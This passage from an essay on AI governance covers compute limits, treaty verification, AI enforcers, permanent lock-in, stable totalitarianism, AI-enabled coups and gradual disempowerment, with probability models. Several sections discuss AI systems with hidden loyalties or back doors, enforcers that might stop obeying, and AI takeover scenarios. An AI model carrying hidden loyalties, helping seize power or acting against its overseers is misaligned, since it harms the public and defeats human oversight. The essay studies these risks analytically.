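The coalition would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, spying, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need roughly two to four years to reach 10^24 operations, so the limit would make a large secret run slow. But they would reach 10^22 in one or two weeks, so enforcing the lower threshold would depend on honest reporting and other ways of catching violators.

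Better algorithms would gradually defeat these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. In a little over four years at that rate, a run that now takes 10^24 operations would take fewer than 10^22 and need no approval. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make AI generally more capable. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to check through interviews and intelligence. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that officials could misuse some of the draft's powers, such as tracking researchers.

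They think the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips, which are still at an early stage, could show whether a chip was training a new model or running an existing one. That would allow more uses with fewer inspections. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent.

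*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several possible agreements and argues that whether states can agree may depend on whether they can check compliance. This makes the missing hardware a political problem as well as a technical one. A government that expects reliable hardware in five years has a reason to delay an agreement, even though it would then have more chips to find.

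To check the enforcers themselves, two countries could train a model together and each keep a copy. They could then compute a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one bit. Each country's inspectors could open a sample of the other's machines and compare fingerprints. If a country had altered 100 of its 10,000 police robots, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it had altered only ten, inspectors would need to open about 2,600 for the same chance.

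A matching fingerprint would show that a robot contained the agreed file, but not that the file was free of hidden loyalties or that the robot had no second computer able to override it. The fingerprint would also change whenever a system learned something, so the countries would have to keep their enforcers unchanged or approve every update together.

| What a rival wants to confirm | Possible now | Still missing |
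|---|---|---|
| Nobody is training a large model in secret | Chip records, electricity data, spying, inspections | A complete count of chips already sold |
| Declared chips do only permitted work | Inspectors with continuous access | Tamper-resistant reporting by the chips |
| Enforcement machines run the agreed model | Opening a random sample | Hardware that both sides trust to report what it runs |
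| The agreed model will obey the treaty | Tests and partial study of its workings | A reliable way to read a model's goals |

The MIRI draft also conflicts with automated enforcement. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone creates AGI that could automate AI research, while the agency that Finnveden and colleagues describe would consist of AGI systems. A halt could allow time to learn how to build trustworthy enforcers, but human inspectors would have to enforce the halt.

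### What governments have agreed

The agreements of late 2026 are much weaker than any of these designs. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for acting on the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord has no legal force, no penalties and no government agency to supervise it, and does not specify what the auditors must test.

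In early December the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If auditors get enough access, this could build the expertise that a treaty would need. But these are private checks on American companies, and the accord gives China no way to see the results.

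The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes descriptions of the agreement from the White House and the Chinese government, and neither passage mentions inspections or limits on what either country may build. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks these results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

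The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

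If the understanding holds, it would rule out AI forces that attack a treaty-breaker on their own authority. It would still permit AI systems that only refuse to take part in a violation, since refusing doesn't launch anything. Treaty-following agents of this limited kind are therefore easier to reconcile with present policy than an independent enforcement agency.

The incident channel also needs domestic reporting rules to be useful. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Even with such rules, neither government could have reported the Hugging Face break-in promptly if it had relied on OpenAI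 to detect it, because the company noticed suspicious activity only six days after the break-in ended.

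## When would lock-in itself be a catastrophe?

Even if automated enforcement worked exactly as its founders intended, it could still cause a catastrophe by making a terrible condition permanent. Ord uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a civilisation that survives but can never escape such a condition.

### Dystopias that nobody, some people or most people want

Ord divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia gives examples of each kind.

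An undesired dystopia is a society that nobody wants but no one can end alone. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined one with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the shocks, but they obey because they fear one another. The second rule would protect almost any other rule just as well, including a weapons ban. If treaty members had to punish both violators and any member that failed to punish them, they might keep enforcing a clause they all privately regretted.

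In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the usual fictional example, and North Korea is arguably a real one within its own borders.

A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants want. In an example of Bostrom's, people hand over more and more work to AI systems or digital copies of human minds until nothing conscious is left. This could happen because computers can't be conscious, or because unconscious systems outcompete conscious ones. The systems might build an impressive civilisation and insist that their lives were good, but if wellbeing requires consciousness, nobody would benefit. A less exotic case would be a world that had permanently adopted one cruel religion with nearly everyone's sincere support.

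A desired dystopia is the hardest kind to detect from inside. People who hate the electric shocks or fear Orwell's secret police know that something is wrong, and a secret ballot would reveal it. In a desired dystopia, voters would approve of their society because they would judge it by the same values that made it bad, and its victims might have no vote. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, counts the treatment of billions of animals in the modern meat industry among today's injustices. If he is right, asking people whether they are happy with their society would never reveal this injustice.

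Whether a world counts as a dystopia also depends on one's moral theory. Suppose life were permanently as good for everyone as it is for the most privileged people in today's richest countries. Most people would be delighted, but a classical utilitarian might call this a dystopia because so much more happiness was possible. Someone who cared mainly about preventing suffering might not object to Bostrom's unconscious world.

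Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) classifies outcomes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it stays on a plateau, never recovers from a collapse, or keeps collapsing. In a flawed realisation, it reaches maturity but in a dismal and irreparable way, as in the unconscious civilisation. These categories divide outcomes differently from Ord's. An enforcement agency that halted all research for ever would cause permanent stagnation, even if everyone under it was content. A tyrant who ruled for ever with every possible technology would be a flawed realisation.

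### Why totalitarian governments ended

Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), examines whether an enforced dystopia could last. A totalitarian government tries to remake its subjects, using an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media, the armed forces and the economy. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. By the estimates Caplan cites, about 65 million died in Maoist China, 25 million at the hands of the Nazis and 20 million in the Soviet Union. Ordinary authoritarian governments, which are less interested in changing human nature, have been much more durable.

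Nazi Germany ended because it lost a war. Caplan sees no serious internal opposition to Hitler once he was dictator, and thinks Hitler could have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their systems softened only after they died. Nikita Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping returned farming to private hands in all but name. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms later got out of control, and the Soviet Union broke up.

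According to Caplan, these systems were most secure when they performed worst, while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, so poor performance does not explain why they later changed. Reform came in comparatively good times, when new leaders were no longer willing to accept the loss of lives and wealth.

Those leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A government can hide this from its future leaders by cutting the country off, as communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas. It grows weaker than its neighbours and may fall so far behind that others can remove it at little risk.

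A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. It could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation would help it last, because officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against dangerous change. A handful of totalitarian states that divided up the world, as in Orwell's novel, might also last, though any of them could liberalise and make the others look bad.

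He bases this on very few cases, and counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as a single data point. The explanation fits the Soviet Union and China well, but a third large totalitarian state might have ended for some other reason.

### What could make totalitarianism last?

Caplan worries less about better surveillance than about technologies that could expose or prevent secret sceptics inside the ruling party. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat came from sceptics within the party. Brain scans might reveal their doubts, and drugs might make people docile without making them less productive. Genetic tests could keep independent-minded people out of the party, and genetic engineering could stop them from being born. Life extension would make succession rare. Some of these technologies might also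 make the government less violent, because it would need little terror to control a docile population.

Caplan fears world government more than any other political change. He expects one to emerge gradually and democratically, if at all, perhaps through regional unions like the European Union or a global environmental agency that needed more and more power over national economies. It might later decay into totalitarianism. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people better than the present system, and that a breakthrough in AI could let one country subjugate the others. Caplan replied that modern communications would stop any country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. This reply is weaker for AI than for most inventions, since a rival that learned how a system worked would still need enormous numbers of chips to run it.

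Fear of other catastrophes could lead to tyranny. Caplan warns that exaggerated predictions of doom may become the reason for creating a world government. He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without drastic action, but he thinks history shows that people underrate moderation.

A totalitarian authority might also be bad at guarding against new dangers. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and officials in totalitarian systems are afraid to report bad news. But when Stalin made nuclear weapons the top priority of the Soviet economy, he got them very quickly. A totalitarian world authority might likewise enforce an existing weapons ban ruthlessly but fail to notice a new kind of weapon.

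### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand.

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, but governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
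| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

These numbers are Caplan's judgements, not estimates derived from data, and he says answering the question involves guesswork. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses what it calls a highly simplified calculation to put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%.

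On Caplan's figures, the number of countries matters far more than who controls genetic screening. He puts the risk of a lasting tyranny at 25% if the world becomes a single country and 0.1% if there are at least as many countries as today. That is a 250-fold difference, whereas government control of screening only triples the risk. But the 0.1% is low partly by definition, since a totalitarian government could hardly rule the world while all those countries remained independent. The 25% is more informative, because Caplan strongly opposes world government and still thinks a single world country would have a 75% chance of avoiding a thousand-year tyranny.

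A tyranny that ended after a thousand years might be endurable in Bostrom's sense, because humanity could recover. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but he gives no separate probability for that.

### Would values fixed today include serious mistakes?

A lasting order could be a catastrophe even if its founders were decent people, because their moral views might be mistaken. MacAskill's main example in *What We Owe the Future* is slavery, which societies on every inhabited continent practised and which few people opposed in principle before the eighteenth century. Aristotle argued that some people were slaves by nature, though he knew of critics who thought slavery rested only on force. If the Greeks of his day had been able to make their values permanent, they would probably have made slavery permanent too.

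In March 1861 the US Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later constitutional amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war. A few states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant. Had it passed, a later generation could have ignored or repealed it, but an army of AI systems loyal to the constitution might have enforced it for ever.

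The argument from moral error generalises from such cases. Past societies were confident about their values and badly mistaken, and people today have no strong reason to think they are the first to get everything right. Even a fairly wise society would probably get something wrong. If it had a 90% chance of answering each of ten independent moral questions correctly, it would have only a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

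A society chosen at random from history would probably hold some serious errors, whichever views are correct. Societies have held incompatible views about slavery, religious freedom and the status of women, and where two views contradict each other, at least one is wrong. This argument does not assume that there has been progress, so it holds even if, as a sceptic might object, people always judge the past by present standards and so see any change as progress.

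A better reply is that some changes are losses. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 but only about 1,300 in 1904, after it adopted a constitution designed to exclude them. Germany went from a democracy to a dictatorship within months in 1933. People who value democracy and basic rights may reasonably want to protect them from changes like these. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill notes that refusing to lock in one's values might even seem reckless if fascists could later take over.

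But he adds that a fascist could reason in the same way about liberal democracy. If fear of later corruption justified permanence, it would do so for whoever was in power. Defenders of democracy need a reason that their opponents can't copy, and the best one is probably that free speech, elections and the right to leave help people discover their mistakes. West Germany's 1949 constitution protects a few such principles. It forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the principle of human dignity, but leaves most other matters open to change.

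The argument from moral error is much stronger against a permanent moral code than against a narrow weapons ban. Founders could be wrong about religion, punishment and animals and still be right that nobody should release a pathogen able to kill everyone.

### Rulers who never die and subjects designed to approve

So far, death has limited how long any tyrant could rule. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Longer lives would also give rulers a stronger motive to hold on to power, since they would enjoy it for longer.

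*Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, an article on the longevity site Lifespan.io, replies that most tyrants are overthrown or killed, and that a longer life would give assassins more chances. This is a good reply to life extension alone, since an ageless ruler with a 5% chance of losing power each year would have only an even chance of lasting about fourteen years. It is weak against the scenario with copies, because the copies would replace the officers and colleagues who usually carry out coups. The article also points to the spread of democracy over the past two centuries, but that trend has faltered. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024.

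If it becomes possible to select the preferences of new AI systems and children, as MacAskill expects, a dictator could also create a population that sincerely supported the regime. The dictator would not need surveillance or terror, because nobody would want to rebel. The result would be a desired dystopia, which free elections could not expose.

Caplan and MacAskill disagree about what would happen if parents chose their children's traits. Caplan thinks parents want such different things that their children would be as varied as people are today, only healthier and cleverer, so he would leave genetic engineering to individuals and keep governments out of it. MacAskill worries that parents would pass on the moral outlook of their day. He draws on the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and thinks moral progress may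 work the same way. Both could be right, because parents may want very different talents and temperaments while nearly all wanting children who share the prevailing morality. For example, slaveholding parents in 1800 might well have chosen children who saw nothing wrong with slavery.

Adults could fix their own beliefs as well. MacAskill suggests that a religious zealot might choose a certainty that no evidence could ever shake, or that a party member might prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. Moderate people might face social pressure to make themselves incapable of sympathy for views their community abhorred. Some choices would also remove the motive to reverse them. For example, someone who chose to want to obey a particular teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would be unlikely ever to undo the choice.

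People now have some protection from bad governments because they can leave, but the Cato Institute argues that under a world government they could no longer "vote with their feet". Caplan adds that competition to keep workers and capital pushes governments to treat people well, and that countries can learn what works from neighbours with different policies. MacAskill thinks a global dictator is more likely than most people to be sadistic or psychopathic.

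### Could AI entrench beliefs without a ruler?

Beliefs might also become fixed without anyone intending it. Language models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and developers train new models on what those people write next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

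They first built a mathematical model in which many people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements of it and tells the AI their estimate. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports back. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. In the next round, the AI learns from their overconfident estimates.

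Let N be the number of people plus the one AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 0.1 means giving someone's evidence a tenth of its claimed weight. The group settles on a false answer with certainty when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

and reaches the truth otherwise. Above the threshold, the evidence that people count twice grows exponentially, while real measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so new evidence has less and less effect. With 100 people, both trust levels need only exceed 0.1. With a million, 0.001 would be enough if trust stayed the same as the group grew, though Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each member of a larger group less weight.

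They then ran a simulation with 100 AI agents playing members of the public. Each agent held an opinion on one of four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, the agents consulted an AI authority that they treated as an expert, although it had learned its views from them. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulation shows that the loop can narrow opinion, but the agents were language models instructed to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence. Outside the simulation, people can check claims for themselves, and AI systems can learn from sources other than their users.

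The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over one year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how far apart they were on average, focusing on concepts about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

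They also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Their measure tracks which concepts people mention, so it could fall even if opinions about those concepts stayed as varied as before. A year of conversations also can't show whether beliefs have become permanently hard to change. These data provide only weak support for the claim that AI is already entrenching mistakes, though the mathematical model clearly describes how it could.

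### Could the enforcers themselves be victims?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman left open whether their methods for keeping AI enforcers loyal would wrong the enforcers. If an enforcer were conscious, resetting it after years of experience might be something like killing it.

An agency that assigned one AI watcher to each of eight billion people and reset every watcher once a month would carry out 96 billion resets a year. For comparison, demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If each reset wronged the watcher even slightly, an agency that protected humanity for a million years might do far more harm than it prevented.

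Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious, or otherwise matter morally, in the near future. Asking the AI inspectors about their experiences would not help much, since their makers would have trained them to accept the work. People might overlook real experiences in machines or, as in Bostrom's unconscious civilisation, credit machines with experiences they do not have.

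Philosophers also disagree about whether AI servants would be wronged if they were content to serve. Steve Petersen has defended making robots that want to serve, because serving would fulfil them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if an AI system deserves the same moral consideration as a person, its designers should give it a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to question its values. An AI inspector with that freedom might decide to stop enforcing the ban.

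Founders could reduce the possible wrong by using simple AI systems for routine monitoring, and by storing an experienced inspector's memories instead of deleting them when it retires. Resetting inspectors less often would also help, but it would give their goals more time to drift.

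## How likely is lasting lock-in, and how does it weigh against catastrophe?

A tyranny or a weapons ban can become permanent only if it survives its early years, when rivals are still strong and enforcement is incomplete. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that rulers could do this in stages. The leaders of a new world government might be secure for only ten years at first, but they could use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the following forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

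### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

Suppose the rulers have a 20% chance of losing power in the first ten years, and each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before. If the risk halves at each stage, the risks add up to a finite total (40%), and the rulers have about a 65% chance of staying in power forever. If the risk stays at 20% per stage, they will eventually lose power. The table adds a third case, in which the annual risk stays at its first-decade level of 2.2%.

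| Chance of still holding power after | 70 years (3 stages) | 310 years (5 stages) | 10,230 years (10 stages) | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk halves at each stage | 68% | 66% | 65% | 65% |
| Risk stays at 20% per stage | 51% | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| Risk stays at 2.2% per year | 21% | 0.1% | Practically 0% | 0% |

Even a steady 20% risk per stage is an optimistic assumption for the rulers. Because each stage is twice as long as the last, the yearly risk has to halve each time, reaching about 0.004% by the tenth stage. To have any chance of never losing power, rulers must reduce it faster than that. Scheffer and colleagues found no such decline in premodern states, whose risk of ending rose for two centuries and then levelled off.

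Observers could learn little from a regime's survival alone about which case they were in. Someone who began with even odds between the first two cases and then watched a regime last seventy years should put the chance that it was escaping at 57%. Observers would learn more by watching the things that bring rulers down. It would be a bad sign if coup attempts became rarer, loyal machines replaced soldiers, and the last strong rival gave up. Observers should also look for dangers that the rulers could not reduce. If one such danger had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the regime each year, the 65% chance of lasting 10,230 years would fall to 23%.

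Beating foreign rivals might even make the rulers less safe at home. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups" in a country that wins a race to superintelligence. Whoever controlled the winning system could overthrow the government, and an engineer or a hacker might gain that control through a hidden back door.

The rulers could also entrench more over time. They might begin by securing their hold on power and later make particular laws permanent. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. He thinks America's founders may already have passed it. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI institutions on its constitution, some values written down in the 1780s could last for an extremely long time.

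### How much will this century decide?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread, so he is forecasting how much of today's uncertainty about the far future will be gone by 2100. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds. A fall of a third would move a well-informed observer's estimate of the chance of an excellent future from 50% to about 79% or about 21% by 2100, which is a large change but still leaves a lot undecided.

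MacAskill expects most of the fall in variance to come from events other than extinction or an AI takeover. Whether that is plausible depends on how much surviving civilisations differ in value. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20%. If surviving futures are spread evenly across the range from worthless to perfect, finding out whether humanity survives removes 37% of the variance. If one in ten is perfect and the rest are worthless, it removes only 2%. MacAskill's estimate is consistent with his view that most surviving futures would fall far short of the best.

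His first reason is that AGI is likely to arrive. When he wrote in August 2025, the forecast on Metaculus was a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he also gives a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) starts within ten years. During such an explosion, a small lead could quickly become a decisive one. New weapons and ideologies would give leaders reasons to build surveillance systems. Longer lives and easily defended star systems could then help them keep power.

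MacAskill also points out that rulers have often tried to entrench their beliefs. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass in England. These examples are mixed evidence that such attempts succeed, because Catharism never recovered but Catholics have been able to celebrate Mass legally in England since 1791.

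In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi say that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. This is compatible with 80,000 Hours' estimate that stable totalitarianism is less than 1% likely, because MacAskill and Assadi also count harmless or good lock-in, such as a lasting liberal constitution or a fair division of the stars. All these estimates are judgements, with no historical record of permanent lock-in to test them against.

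### Seizing power with AI

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a country, including an established democracy. AI systems loyal to one person could replace the soldiers, officials and workers who can now refuse to cooperate. The head of an AI project might also plant hidden loyalties in systems that the army later adopts. Or they might keep the most capable systems for private use and use millions of copies for strategy, weapons development and hacking. Controlling a small part of the armed forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening.

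Davidson and colleagues mainly discuss coups within one country. They suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States, or whichever country leads in AI, and expand from there. But a coup does not guarantee permanent rule. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily language models help users gain power, cites a definition of extreme power concentration as acquiring power, disempowering everyone else, and entrenching the result. If there were a 10% chance of a successful coup in a leading country, a 30% chance that it led to world domination, and a 65% chance that the ruler then reached escape velocity, the chance of permanent rule would be about 2%.

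Readers of the online forum LessWrong debated whether preventing coups would always help. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. One reader argued that if a coup would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely, it would be a gain whenever the risk of an AI takeover was above 10%. Another replied that a coup using AI succeeds only if the AI hands power back to the coup's human leader, which suggests that alignment is going well and that an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. If the risk in such cases were only 5%, the coup would do twice as much harm as it prevented. It also might not end the race between countries.

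The reply seems right only if AI systems don't use the coup's leader as a temporary front. Davidson and colleagues add that many precautions work against both dangers. For example, an audit for secret loyalties to a person may also find a system with goals of its own. Other precautions could backfire. One reader warned that leaders who fear a coup may put their own allies in charge of AI companies or speed up the race with China.

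### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that steady progress in AI could permanently disempower humanity, even if each system does what its designers intend. Governments now need their citizens to work and pay taxes. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, governments would have much less reason to represent citizens, while AI would give them more influence over what citizens believe. An economy run by AI could also indefinitely support a culture that stops people from being productive, whereas such cultures tended to die out in the past.

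This could happen while people grew richer. If their share of the world's wealth shrank by 2% a year, it would fall to half its starting level in 34 years and to 13% in a century, but in a fast-growing economy everyone might still have more each year.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies and data centres, so the income would go to them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages. AI might produce most films and news, but people with money would still choose what to watch. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and could agree to stop. The critique concludes that power is more likely to end up with a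 very small number of people. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The critique also describes a scenario in which its own conclusion could be wrong. About twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, and the companies that spend least on truthfulness grow fastest. People come to believe that AI systems deserve resources of their own, partly because this belief justifies what they are already doing. A minority sees the danger and saves its money, but its share keeps shrinking. This scenario is more worrying than a plot that somebody might expose, because no one has to be deceived against their will.

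If people lost influence slowly, they would have time to notice and respond, as the critique points out. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume steady technological progress, which wars or economic crises could interrupt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. That is a reason to start work on one early, but later generations, with better AI to help them, might still find one.

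### When is a strong regime worth the risk?

A simple model can compare these dangers with extinction. Suppose that without a strong global regime, humanity has a 20% chance of going extinct. The regime would reduce this to 2%, but if humanity survives, there is a probability d that the regime turns into a permanent bad order. Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0 and the bad order b. The regime is worth having if

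0.98 × [(1 − d) + db] > 0.8

which is the same as

d < 0.184/(1 − b)

If the bad order is worth nothing, d must be below about 18%. The limit rises to 37% if the bad order is half as valuable as a good future, and falls to 9% if it is as bad as a good future is good.

The same reasoning explains MacAskill and Assadi's conclusion about their world government. A guaranteed loss of 5% of the future's value outweighs the benefit of removing a 1% risk of extinction, but it would be well worth accepting if the government reduced the risk from 20% to 2%. People who agree about the harms of world government can therefore disagree about whether to have one because they disagree about the danger it would prevent.

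The model's most serious omission is that a bad order could also arise without the regime, for example through a coup or a slow loss of influence. If c is the chance of this given that humanity survives without the regime, the highest acceptable d rises by 0.82 percentage points for every percentage point of c.

| Value of the bad order | Limit on d if c is 0% | If c is 10% | If c is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
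| Half a good future | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Nothing | 18% | 27% | 43% |
| As bad as a good future is good | 9% | 17% | 34% |

Someone who thinks lock-in is likely anyway should therefore be more willing to accept a regime, if it would stop others from imposing something worse. Caplan's estimates weigh against accepting one, because he puts the chance of tyranny at 25% under a single world country and 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall. If those figures applied to permanent tyranny, the regime would fail the test if the bad order were worth nothing, but pass if it were worth half as much as a good future.

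The limits also assume that extinction leaves the universe empty, which MacAskill doubts. He thinks that if people died out but most other mammals survived, another species would have a better than even chance of eventually building a civilisation. Failing that, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If these civilisations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. The regime would then be worth having only if d were below about 5%, assuming that the bad order was worth nothing and c was zero. A regime that ruled for ever would also prevent any such replacement for our civilisation.

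Uncertainty about how bad the order would be has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it would be worth half a good future and a 10% chance that it would be ten times as bad as a good future is good. Its average value is then −0.55, and the limit on d is 12%, which is much closer to the figure for a terrible order than one might expect given the 90% chance of a positive outcome. Founders should therefore worry most about the worst forms their regime could take, even if these are unlikely.

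The model also treats the choice as permanent. A regime that handed over its powers after the most dangerous period could prevent extinction with a much smaller d, if people could make sure it did so.

### Bostrom's rule of maximising "OK outcomes"

Bostrom proposed that people who want to do the most good for everyone should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule Maxipok.

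In the model above, the rule gives the right answer when the bad order is worth nothing. If the order counts as an existential catastrophe, the rule rejects any regime with d above 18%, however bad the order is. It therefore wrongly rejects regimes with d between 18% and 37% if the order is worth half as much as a good future, and wrongly accepts those with d between 9% and 18% if the order is as bad as a good future is good. An order only 5% worse than a good future isn't an existential catastrophe, so the rule doesn't count the loss.

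MacAskill and Assadi make the criticism more exact by dividing the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, its total effect is

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term, the only one Bostrom's rule includes, is the gain from avoiding catastrophe. The second is the gain from making a surviving civilisation better. Their world government scores +1% on the first and −5% on the second, for a net loss of 4%.

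In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that the second term could be the larger one. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the surviving future will on average be 10% as good as it could be. Removing all risk would add 2% of the best possible value (20% × 10%), while perfecting the surviving future would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising the surviving future's average value from 10% to 12.5% of the best possible would do as much good as eliminating the risk. These figures compare the sizes of the two problems, not how easy they are to solve. MacAskill accepts that improving the future is probably harder, and regards this as the strongest objection to his view.

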